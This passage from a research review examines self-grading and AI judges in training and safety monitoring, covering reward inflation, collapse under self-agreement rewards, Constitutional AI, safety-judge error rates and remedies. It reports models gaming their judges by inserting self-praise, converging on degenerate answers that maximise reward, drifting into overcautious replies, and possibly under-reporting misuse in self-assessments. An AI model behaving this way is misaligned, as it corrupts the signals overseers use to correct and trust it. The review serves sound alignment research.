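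After training, the panel failed mainly because two of its three judges passed almost everything. Shared blind spots contributed less: if the judges' errors had been independent, their individual false-pass rates would still have let 47% of wrong answers through, not far below the actual 55%. Shared errors mattered more before training, when the panel passed 44% of wrong answers but would have passed only 24% if judges with the false-pass rates measured at that stage had erred independently.

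When the panel's verdict was the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy didn't change. Training a Qwen policy against a Llama judge alone still left a gap of about 40 points between the judge's verdicts and the truth. An outside judge is therefore not enough if the policy can learn what that judge accepts, although Zhou got good results from judges that solved the problem themselves first.

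Selecting strongly on the model's own verdict had a similar effect without any training. Zhou had a small Qwen model write sixteen programs for each of 120 problems, then picked one that the model accepted. The gap between the share of selected programs the model accepted and the share that passed real tests grew from 20 percentage points with one program to 59 with sixteen. The programs selected from sixteen passed the tests 29% of the time, compared with 27% for a single attempt.

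### Where the gap stayed small

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the policy's reasoning, so training started with many wrong answers. Models that could reason at length started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy was 89% and the judge was slightly too strict.

A judge can be poor even when the gap is small, as the example with rare harm showed. In the run with 84% accuracy, the gap after training was 9 points, but the judge still passed 54% of the wrong answers.

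The result also depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B showed weaker inflation when it judged itself. Zhou attributes this to its strictness, since it passed only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start. Gemma-3-12B showed inflation in three of five runs, where the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points, and none in the other two. If that rate is typical, a team that trains a Gemma model once has a 40% chance of seeing no problem and concluding that the method is sound.

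Gemma's answers got much longer in the runs that inflated, where 40% to 44% hit the length limit, up from 14%. Qwen's convincing wrong answers got shorter. So answer length can be a useful warning sign for one model and misleading for another.

### Rewards for agreement and confidence

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested agreement among a model's own answers as a reward in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* A Qwen model with extra maths training answered each problem 32 times, and each answer earned 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

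The experiment used three sets of maths problems for training and competition problems from outside those sets for testing. At its peak, accuracy was about double the untrained model's. On two of the training sets, the model did about as well as one that had learned from the correct answers. On the third, a harder set called DAPO with about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose at a similar rate until between 400 and 600 training steps, then fell sharply.

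The reward jumped as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the number 1. This earned the maximum reward because the reward depended on agreement among 32 answers, which were now identical. A team that tracked only the reward would have thought the model was performing best just as it stopped doing maths.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with five rewards on a smaller Qwen model. They varied the main training settings, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. With the most stable combination they found, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

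Rewarding either agreement or "self-certainty" (the confidence measure Zhao and colleagues had used) led to a slow decline. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because that probability is the product of every token's probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer gets 0.35 and a hundred-token answer gets about 0.00003.

Two other rewards averaged the model's uncertainty over the tokens, which removes the advantage of short answers. But a phrase the model has just written is easy to predict, so repeating it lowers the average, and the models filled their answers with repetition. Shen and colleagues used one of these two rewards for safety. Because He and colleagues tested it only on maths, their result doesn't show that a model trained to refuse harmful requests would start repeating itself, but it is a reason to check.

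Rewarding a model based on its own verdict seems to strengthen what it already tends to say. He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model just became more certain of its original answer, whether or not it was correct.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that rewarding agreement helped only models with extra maths training. A general-purpose Qwen model improved on science problems at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Zhao and colleagues had found the self-certainty reward stable when the current version of the model did the scoring, so Zhao's result may not hold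 for longer runs or other models.

Llama 3.2 at first failed to learn from agreement, but it could do so after Rahman and colleagues trained it on worked reasoning. It did better still if it had also been trained on a large amount of maths text beforehand. Training it on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't help. The researchers think what matters is whether a model's reasoning really supports its answers, because a model whose reasoning doesn't can memorise answers and reach a high reward without learning anything general.

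### Fixed mistakes and moving ones

Models can tolerate a surprising number of wrong rewards. Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct answers in their training data with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept most of their gains in maths and science even when 70% of the labels were wrong, though Llama's results got worse at 50%. It seems odd that these labels did less damage than rewarding agreement among the model's own answers, since the answer they agree on is often right.

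A likely explanation is that the wrong labels were fixed in advance. The policy could learn those mistakes, but it couldn't create new wrong labels by changing its answers. When the label is the model's most common answer, training can change the label as well as the answers, and the easiest way for the model to agree with the label is to give the same answer every time.

Shafayat and colleagues tested fixed labels by recording the untrained model's most common answer to each problem and using it as the label throughout training. Accuracy rose about as much as before, and training was much more stable.

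This does not necessarily contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding that their model exploited a frozen copy of itself but not the current version, because a frozen copy is different from a fixed label. The copy scores whatever new text the policy produces, so training can push the policy toward text that the copy overrates. A fixed label rewards only one answer to each problem, however persuasive the text around it. Since safe answers to a request rarely match one another, a frozen safety judge is more like the copy than the label.

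### Runs that did not collapse

Training on very few problems also avoided collapse. He et al. trained for 600 steps on sets of different sizes and saw collapse with 512 or more problems, but not with 32 or 128. He et al. and Shafayat et al. both found that a model can safely train on a small test set before answering it, using agreement as the reward.

Shafayat and colleagues think these runs were stable because the model soon gives the same answer every time to each of the few problems. Every answer then earns the same reward, and training has almost no further effect. Another team, He and colleagues, think the model makes small, local changes that leave its general behaviour intact. They found that its probabilities moved twice as far from the original model's with 512 problems as with 32. Both explanations may be right, but in either case the runs were stable partly because the model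 soon stopped changing much. Stability of this kind is less useful for safety training, which has to cover a wide range of requests.

Training only on easy problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse in three passes through the easiest third of DAPO. They could also pick easy problems without an answer key, by choosing those on which the model's answers already agreed. The reward soon reached about 0.9, which again left the model little to learn from. Developers would most want help with hard problems, where the model is often wrong.

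In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was nearly always wrong. Training reinforced those wrong answers, yet accuracy on two other maths tests went up. The researchers suggest that becoming more decisive helps on any problem where the model already leans towards the right answer. If so, a better test score doesn't prove that the verdicts used in training were accurate. By analogy, a model could become safer on average while training reinforced particular harmful answers, though nobody has shown this with the same kind of experiment.

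In the most encouraging exception, He et al. had Qwen models give explicit verdicts on their own solutions to Countdown puzzles and used those verdicts as the reward. A Countdown player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Finding a solution takes some searching, but checking one only requires doing the arithmetic. The share of correct verdicts fell at around step 200, apparently because the policy had started to exploit the judge, but then recovered and settled above 50%. True performance rose throughout.

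This fits Rad and colleagues' prediction that an error-prone judge still helps if it favours correct answers. Skill at following instructions also helped. A version of the model with instruction training improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two judging prompts, while the version without that training improved with only one. Zhou's judges failed at school maths, where checking an answer usually means solving the problem again, so the two results may differ because some answers are easier to check than others.

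Li (2026), in *Co-RL*, trained several models together on rewards derived from one another, without access to correct answers, and reports average gains of 3.0% to 8.6% on text tasks. Using models of different families and sizes reduced their shared errors and made collapse less likely. This is more hopeful than Zhou's result with a panel of judges, but Zhou's judges stayed fixed while the policy learned to satisfy them, whereas Li's models all learned at once. Neither experiment concerned safety.

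### Sixty runs with no criteria

All these tasks had a correct answer. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026), which Zhong calls a toy project, tested self-reward without one. Qwen3.5-2B, a very small chat model, answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, the risks of AI and moral dilemmas. After each answer, a follow-up message asked the model what reward it wanted to give, from 0 to 9, without saying what a good answer was. That number was then used as the answer's reward.

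Training rewarded the rating only for being a valid number, so it never directly favoured high ratings. In half of the 60 runs, the follow-up only asked for a rating. In the other half, the follow-up stated that the model was in training and could use the chance to shape itself.

All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have humanlike feelings, one wrote like a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. The untrained model always said it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, while trained ones identified as anything from Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China". One model learned to grade its answer within the answer itself, calling it "a full Band 10/10". An answer can therefore influence its own rating even when training never rewards high ratings.

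Chance probably explains much of the variety. The untrained model already gave high ratings. When it answered the simple request for a rating with a single number, the number was 9 in 42 of 71 cases. Zhong used the same kind of training as SDGO. If fifteen of sixteen answers get a 9 and one gets an 8, the usual formula for this training counts each 9 as +0.26 and the 8 as −3.87, the same values as if the 8 had been a 0. An arbitrary difference in ratings can therefore have a large effect on what the model learns, and without criteria there is little to correct the drift.

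Zhong did not test which parts of the setup mattered, and training may disrupt a 2-billion-parameter model much more easily than a large one. The untrained model always denied being conscious or having feelings, while many of the trained models claimed one or the other. Those claims need particular caution because many of the models that made them also answered yes to almost any question.

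## Safety training and safety checks that rely on the model's own judgment

Unlike most of those training experiments, studies of safety training have no answer key, so they have to rely on the opinions of people or another model. They also rarely leave all the judging to the model being trained.

### Constitutional AI

In the best-known example, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had a model critique and rewrite its own harmful answers, then used a separate feedback model to supply the harm labels for reinforcement learning. People did not label harm, but they wrote the 16 principles and 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and they supplied all the helpfulness labels. Bai and colleagues describe their choice of principles as ad hoc and think a wider group of people should redevelop them.

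People also did the final scoring. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply to each message. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 of these choices for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of their models. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players, in which only the differences between scores mean anything. (Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.)

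The models trained by reinforcement learning on AI harm labels were less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human harm labels. Crowdworkers found the model that had only learned to imitate its own rewritten answers less harmful than a model trained purely to be helpful, but more harmful than the one trained on human harm labels. Constitutional AI therefore did better than human labelling only after its second stage, in which the feedback model judged the answers.

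The comparison also somewhat favoured the model trained on AI labels. Anthropic collected the human harm labels before it told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones, and ran the final scoring afterwards. The model trained on human labels lost harmlessness points late in its training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this was because it became more evasive. The same model kept getting less harmful on another measure, a score from 0 to 4 that predicts how harmful crowdworkers would find a conversation. Part of the AI-labelled model's lead may therefore reflect a change in what Anthropic wanted. Being able to rewrite a principle in minutes, when new human labels take much longer to collect, is an advantage of the method, but it doesn't show that the AI judged harm better than people did.

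Bai and colleagues tested the AI's judgment directly on 438 pairs of answers, having already decided which answer in each pair was better. They wrote 217 of the pairs to be harder than the rest, mostly with subtle kinds of harm. Their largest models, with 52 billion parameters, came close to the accuracy of a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, especially when they reasoned step by step first.

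Bai and colleagues read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model and found that its criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated. The rewritten answers were still generally less harmful. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked only for a less harmful answer, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. Since the critique is the only step in which the model grades itself, the method's success is weak evidence that a large model can grade its own safety accurately. The instruction to remove harmful content may account for most of the improvement.

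(A preference model trained on human feedback scored these rewrites. It gave each further revision a higher score for harmlessness and a lower one for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable as they get higher.)

Models trained for too long became harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or filled their replies with stock reassurance. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one such model correctly said no, then added "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen. Nothing in that reply is unsafe, so a score for harm alone would not have revealed the problem. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers and drew on all 16 principles when labelling, instead of using the same one for every label. They judged these changes mostly by reading the results, without measuring how much each one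 helped.

### Repetitions with small models

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, a model less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's. After some training in following instructions, Llama critiqued and rewrote its answers to harmful questions, and Zhang trained it on about 10,000 of the rewrites. The retrained model then wrote two answers to each question, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful one. Zhang used about 5,000 of these choices to train the model in the final stage.

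After training, 42% of harmful requests still succeeded, down from 71%. Zhang reports this as a 40.8% reduction, which is correct as a relative figure. The model's helpfulness score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. The score dropped by a full point in the second turn, compared with 0.2 points in the first.

Some answers also ended with repeated lines like "Have a great day! :)". Zhang traced this to the rewrites, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis that the model learned to imitate. The self-critiques were meant to find harm, not harmless flaws like repeated emojis. Zhang suggests that another model could clean the rewrites before training.

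Zhang concludes that only larger models can improve themselves, but an experiment on one small model can't establish that. It also can't show how much Llama's own critiques contributed, because Zhang compared only the starting model with the final one, and GPT-4o made all the choices in between. GPT-4o's preferences could cause problems too. In the published example, a user asks about the most effective bank robbers in history. One answer declines, saying the question would take too much research, while the other explains that bank robbery is a serious crime and shouldn't be celebrated. GPT-4o chose the first, which is the kind of evasive answer Anthropic had been trying to get rid of.

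Chacón Menke and Phan tested self-critique without any training or outside judge. They altered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters so that the models no longer refused, then gave them 90 harmful prompts. Each model answered, critiqued its answer and rewrote it once. The two models based on Llama improved most, and the one trained to reason at length produced no harmful rewrites in several of the six categories of harm. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify their answers as harmful. Some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. In Constitutional AI, a rewrite based on such a critique would go into the training data as an example to imitate.

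The difference may have come from the alteration, which damaged some models more than others. On a yes-or-no test of everyday morality, Qwen's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because it almost always answered that nothing was wrong. The altered model still scored between 68% and 88% across categories on a multiple-choice safety test, so a developer who used only that test would have greatly overestimated its judgment. The researchers had altered only Qwen's habit of refusing, but its moral judgment got worse too. Ordinary training is much gentler, but when the same weights both answer and judge, it carries a similar risk that changing a model's answers will also worsen its judgment.

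### Training on other models' safety verdicts

Many recent methods use other models as judges. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) tested one called Self-MOA on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. "Weak supervision" here means verdicts from automated judges instead of human labels. The researchers first removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on 15,582 harmful answers.

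Self-MOA then runs in a loop. Helper models write new harmful prompts and disguise their purpose, and the target model answers each prompt several times. Two other models score the answers, Llama-Guard-3 for safety and UltraLM-13B for helpfulness, so the target model never scores its own answers. It trains on pairs of its answers that differ enough in their scores, with a weight of 0.99 on safety and 0.01 on helpfulness. The prompts that got harmful answers become the starting point for new ones, so the attacks change as the model does.

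Self-MOA improved safety by 41.2% on a collection of attack prompts, but the starting models were deliberately unsafe, so a more useful comparison is with copies trained on about 70,000 human-labelled examples. Self-MOA did 17.1% better than these copies on the attack prompts and 12.3% better on a broader safety test, with as little as one-eleventh of the data. The scores came from a safety evaluator that was not used in training. This is better than reusing Llama-Guard-3, which would have missed any unsafe answers the models had learned to get past it.

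The human labels in Self-MOA's comparison may have been easy to beat. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check PKU-SafeRLHF, which appears to be a version of the same dataset, and the model rated 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe. The human annotators had marked the safer of two answers, and often both were harmful. In one pair, a user wants to hide a licence plate to get free petrol, and the "safe" answer suggests where to hide it. A model can still learn something from the less harmful of two bad answers, but it won't learn to refuse. Self-MOA's result therefore shows that automated verdicts can beat one set of human labels, but it doesn't show that they can beat careful human judgment.

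A newer form of Constitutional AI also uses an outside judge. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b answers questions with a constitution in its instructions. The researchers keep the answers and reasoning that comply with the constitution and train the model on them without those instructions, so that it learns to comply unprompted. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from a different company, then checks each new answer against the constitution and supplies the reward during 60 steps of reinforcement learning. This removes any leniency the policy might have towards its own work, but the policy can still learn to give answers that Claude wrongly accepts, as Zhou's policy did with a judge from another model family.

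### The errors of a safety judge

It is hard to measure how many harmful answers such a judge misses, but Kumar and colleagues provide unusually detailed figures. They trained three small models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers in stages, from easy pairs to hard ones. The average rate of harmful answers on three safety tests was 9.9%, compared with 23.5% for the standard method. GPT-4o-mini had judged every answer, so the researchers compared its verdicts with human labels. Two of the researchers labelled 200 answers without seeing its verdicts or knowing which model had written each answer, then settled their disagreements.

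GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human labels on 93% of the answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91%, Llama-Guard-2 on 84.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 82%. Claude Sonnet 5 is the newest of the four and came last, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily agree with a particular team's labels of what is harmful.

GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were almost all of one kind. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it passed an answer that people considered unsafe.

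| | Judge passed | Judge flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People said safe | 87 | 1 | 88 |
| People said unsafe | 13 | 99 | 112 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

These counts give a false-pass rate of 13 out of 112, or 11.6%, close to the 11.2% for Jev. But the rate in normal use could be much higher. Kumar and colleagues picked 100 answers that the judge had passed and 100 that it had flagged, to avoid a sample of mostly safe answers. When a model is fairly safe, the judge passes far more answers than it flags, so its mistaken passes make up a larger share of all the unsafe answers. If 13% of passed answers are also unsafe for the models with a reported harm rate of 9.9%, their true harm rate is about 21.5%, and the judge misses 54% of their unsafe answers.

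Kumar and colleagues argue that a judge that misses unsafe answers makes their improvement look smaller than it is, because the standard method produces more unsafe answers to miss. This is true if the judge misses the same share of every model's unsafe answers. But if the same share of the answers it passes is unsafe for every model, the argument is false, because the safer-looking models have more passed answers and so more missed unsafe ones. The table shows both cases, calculated from the counts above.

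| | Reported harm rate | If the judge misses 11.6% of unsafe answers | If 13% of passed answers are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 23.5% | 25.6% | 33.2% |
| Easy pairs first | 9.9% | 10.0% | 21.5% |
| Improvement (points) | 13.6 | 15.6 | 11.7 |

Neither case is likely to be exactly right. Some of the 200 answers came from models with no safety training. Those models' passed answers are probably unsafe more often, so 13% may be too high for the trained models. The improvement remains in both cases, but the final harm rate could be anywhere from about 10% to more than 20%, and a developer would need a more precise estimate to decide whether to release a model.

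The same judge, GPT-4o-mini, had also filtered the training data. It examined 92,840 pairs from two public datasets, and Kumar and colleagues kept the 10,931 in which it rated the preferred answer safe and the other one unsafe. If it tends to overlook some kind of harm, answers with that harm could enter the training data as examples of safe behaviour, and the trained model's imitations of them would then pass the final test too. The 200 human labels could reveal this, but only if that kind of harm is common enough to appear in such a small sample.

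### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

A model can also judge safety while people are using it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic runs on its Claude models. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, the priority for human review and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation, because the model has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more words.

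On Claude Fable 5, these self-assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the classifier is also a model, these figures measure agreement between two models and don't count harm that both missed. However, according to Zhang and colleagues, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse since June that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

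Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when harm is rare. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful by the classifier's standard, then among a million conversations, self-assessment would catch 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 9,990 others, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. That is acceptable for a first check that takes little compute and is followed by a more careful check of the flagged conversations, which fits Anthropic's description of the assessments as preliminary.

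The check is mainly meant to detect misuse by users. If someone asks for ransomware and Claude refuses, the assessment should still flag the conversation, even though Claude did nothing wrong. The 78% therefore doesn't measure how often Claude notices that one of its own answers was unsafe. That would require a separate figure for conversations in which Claude gave harmful help. Self-attribution bias could affect that figure, because the assessment comes right after Claude's own answer in the same conversation.

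The figures also come from monitoring, so they can't show how accurate the assessments would remain if training used them as a reward. If training rewarded Claude for assessing conversations as harmless, Claude could raise its reward by reporting less misuse without preventing any.

*Building safeguards for Claude* describes tests that Anthropic runs before release to see how Claude responds to clear violations of the company's usage policy, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Anthropic's models grade the responses, and people review them as an additional check. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest reviewers should spend most of their time on responses the grader passed. In their sample, people disagreed with 13 of the 100 passes but only one of the 100 flags.

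### Better test scores without better behaviour elsewhere

Even a test with accurate grades can mislead if the training resembles it too closely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) showed this with older Claude models and a test of how they behave in fictional dilemmas. Training the models on cases like those in the test raised their scores on it but did not improve their results in separate audits.

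Training that was less similar to the test worked better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

These experiments varied the training material but not the grader, so they provide no direct evidence about self-grades. But a model that learns from its own verdicts on disguised harmful requests could show the same pattern. It might do very well on new disguised requests, even when humans grade it, yet be no safer when it writes code or gives medical advice.

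## Experiments on ways to keep a self-grade honest

Researchers have tested several ways to stop a self-grade from inflating when it is used as a reward, mostly on maths, trivia and code. The most informative tests train a model against the grade with the remedy in place, because a remedy that works on a fixed set of answers may fail once the model can adapt to it, as judge panels did. Rewarding an outside score avoids the inflation, but then the self-grade is no longer the reward. Grading in a fresh conversation helped models spot their own faulty code, but nobody seems to have tested it in training that rewards the grade.

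The remedies below start with those tested most directly in training. None of these experiments measured whether a model's grades of harmful answers became more accurate.

### Committing to an answer first

Telling the maths judge to recompute each solution had not made its verdicts independent, so Zhou required it to write down its own answer first and accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The judge could still see the policy's answer, but the false-pass rate fell to 1.2%. The table shows how the same Qwen model judged wrong answers under four procedures.

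| What the judge does | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|
| Scores the answer it is shown | 90.6% |
| Recomputes the solution, then scores | 71.9% |
| Writes its own answer, then compares | 1.2% |
| Solves the problem without seeing the answer | 1.0% |

The first and last rows cover 1,319 problems, and the middle two cover 128. The judge could do the maths, but it tended to accept the answer it was shown unless it had already written down its own. The improvement wasn't just from greater strictness, since the version in the last row still accepted 97% of correct answers. A Llama judge also improved, passing only 3.5% of wrong answers when it had to write its own answer first.

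Zhou tested the strictest version of the remedy in training, in which the judge never sees the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers, so the true rate of passing wrong answers is probably below 1%. That rate had reached 89% when the ordinary verdict was the reward. The difference makes sense because the policy's text can't influence a judge that doesn't read it. The judge's answer works much like the fixed labels that made training more stable for Shafayat and colleagues. Zhou did not train a policy against the version in which the judge sees the policy's answer. In that version, the policy might learn to write text that changes what the judge commits to.

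A Gemma policy showed no inflation in three runs when it was trained on the verdicts of a Qwen judge that solved the problems itself. Only two of the matching runs with the ordinary reward had inflated, so the result covers two cases. The judge was also an outside rater, so the policy was not grading itself.

The remedy takes more compute. In the Gemma experiment, the judge could use up to 2,048 tokens to solve each problem, while the ordinary judge had 256 for its verdict. Training no longer rewarded convincing mistakes, but the policy's maths accuracy stayed about the same over two rounds.

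The judge also has to be able to do the task. When Zhou's judges picked the best of sixteen programs, committing first reduced the gap between passing the judge and passing real tests from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion one. Grading programs is more like grading safety than grading school maths is, because two good programs rarely match word for word. On programs, committing first removed less than half of the gap even for a capable judge.

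### Committing to safety criteria

Before reading a reply, a safety judge could commit to criteria instead of an answer by writing down what a safe reply must include and leave out. For the wifi request, one criterion might be that the reply gives no steps for getting into a network without the owner's permission.

Some training methods already fix their criteria in advance. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model writes criteria from the question and a reference answer. It marks critical facts and safety checks as "Essential", which means a response is invalid if it omits any of them.

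Even with fixed criteria, the judge still has to decide whether a reply meets them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied this problem on medical and science tasks. With weak judges, rewards rose, but scores from a stronger panel of judges from other model families did not show the improvement. Using stronger judges for training greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Even with stronger judges, training made answers more complete but less factually correct, less relevant and worse overall.

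When a criterion requires a response to include something, a model can easily satisfy it by adding that thing. This is a concern for safety criteria such as "warns of the danger", since Chacón Menke and Phan's Llama models often added warnings and left the harmful content in place. Criteria that require something to be absent would be harder to satisfy this way, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggests testing targeted negative criteria.

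A policy that earns rewards for meeting its own criteria can write trivial ones. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), which has a model write criteria and then an answer, acknowledges this risk and adds a second reward for meeting criteria from an outside source. For safety training, a frozen copy of the model could write the criteria from the request alone, so that the policy's answer could not influence them. But the copy's criteria would not cover dangers it can't identify.

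No one seems to have measured whether a judge has a lower false-pass rate on harmful answers when it commits to its criteria before reading them. A basic experiment would be easy to run. One judge would grade the same human-labelled answers twice, once writing its criteria before reading the answers and once after.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to reward the model for grading itself accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a question and then state the probability that its answer was right. They scored this probability with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets its best expected score by stating 70%.

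| Stated probability | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The true probability has the lowest average penalty, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating or by being too modest.

On its own, this score has the weakness described earlier, that a certainly harmful answer graded 0 beats an answer with an 80% chance of being safe. Damani and colleagues avoid it by also paying 1 for a right answer. A model with a true probability p of being right, which it reports accurately, then earns on average

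$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

so a better answer always pays more. If the same reward applied to safety, the answer with an 80% chance of being safe would earn 0.64 and the certainly harmful one 0.

The logarithmic score also favours the true probability, but it doesn't work here because its penalty has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong and labelled as such.

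Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on trivia-style questions from the HotpotQA dataset, removing some of the supporting text so that the model couldn't always know the answer. They trained another copy on maths. The table compares their reward with a reward for correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and guessing would score 0.5.

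| Trained on | Tested on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | Correctness | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | With Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths | Maths | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
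| Maths | Maths | With Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

This is good evidence that training can make a model's confidence more accurate without making its answers much worse. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a probability only lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

The calibration error of 0.03 doesn't by itself show that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gets 62% of questions right and assigns 62% confidence to every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for finding its mistakes. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the trained model did better than that, but in about three of every ten pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it was still more confident in the wrong one. On maths, a separate classifier trained to spot the ordinary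 model's mistakes had a higher AUROC, 0.78, but this required training and running a second model.

Analysing uncertainty also lengthens answers, from 92 tokens on average to 249. Skipping the analysis when using the trained model reduced the average to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error to 0.09. The larger drawback is that training needs a known right answer to every question.

The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects, where the calibration error was 0.21. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) found a similar drop-off with a reward based only on the Brier score. After training on trivia, the error was about 0.16 on trivia and 0.33 on school maths. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. For safety, a developer would have to label answers as safe or harmful, and could do this for only some kinds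 of harm. The accuracy of the grades on other kinds would depend on how well calibration carries over.

Another problem is that accurate grading adds little to the average reward when unsafe answers are rare. If 1% of answers are unsafe, a model that always reports a 99% chance of safety has an average penalty of 0.0099. Identifying every unsafe answer would reduce the penalty to 0, a gain of less than 0.01 per answer. Training on a set in which half the answers are unsafe raises the possible gain to 0.25, but the model may then overstate the danger of its answers in ordinary use. Damani and colleagues tested only questions with known answers, and nobody seems to have trained a model this way on safety labels.

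### Adding a reward that the judge can't change

Developers can also tie part of the reward to something other than the judge's opinion. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model trained to predict how a computer system will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. A language model judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The trained model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions.

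The Qwen team responded with three changes. For some of the data, a program checked the prediction and gave it full marks or none. Wherever only one output could be correct, the judge had to look for an exact match, so praise couldn't raise the score. The team also passed the judge only the prediction, without the policy's reasoning. This last change is easy to make and would suit almost any self-grade, but it can't remove praise that is part of the answer.

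The team credits the program's checks with reducing reward hacking, but gives no separate figure for the effect of each change. The judge's scores counted nine times as much as the program's checks, so the checks look like a weak safeguard. If that means a weighted average on the 25-point scale, failing the program's check lowers the score by 2.5 points, while praise that adds one point on each of the five qualities raises it by 4.5. The judge was also apparently a separate model, so the evidence is more about judges in general than about self-grades.

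*Kimi K2*, an account by the Chinese company Moonshot AI of a large model it released in 2025, describes a closer link between self-grading and checkable tasks. The model acts as its own critic on tasks without a clear right answer, such as writing a research report. On maths and code, its rewards come instead from known solutions or software tests, as *Born To Be Agentic* explains. Moonshot also trains the critic on the model's attempts at these checkable tasks, which keeps correcting the critic's judgement where the truth is known.

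This helps with research reports only if better judgement on maths and code carries over to them. The closest measurement is Damani and colleagues' result on unfamiliar subjects, which suggests a partial benefit. But their test questions had right answers, and judging harm may differ more from maths than those subjects did.

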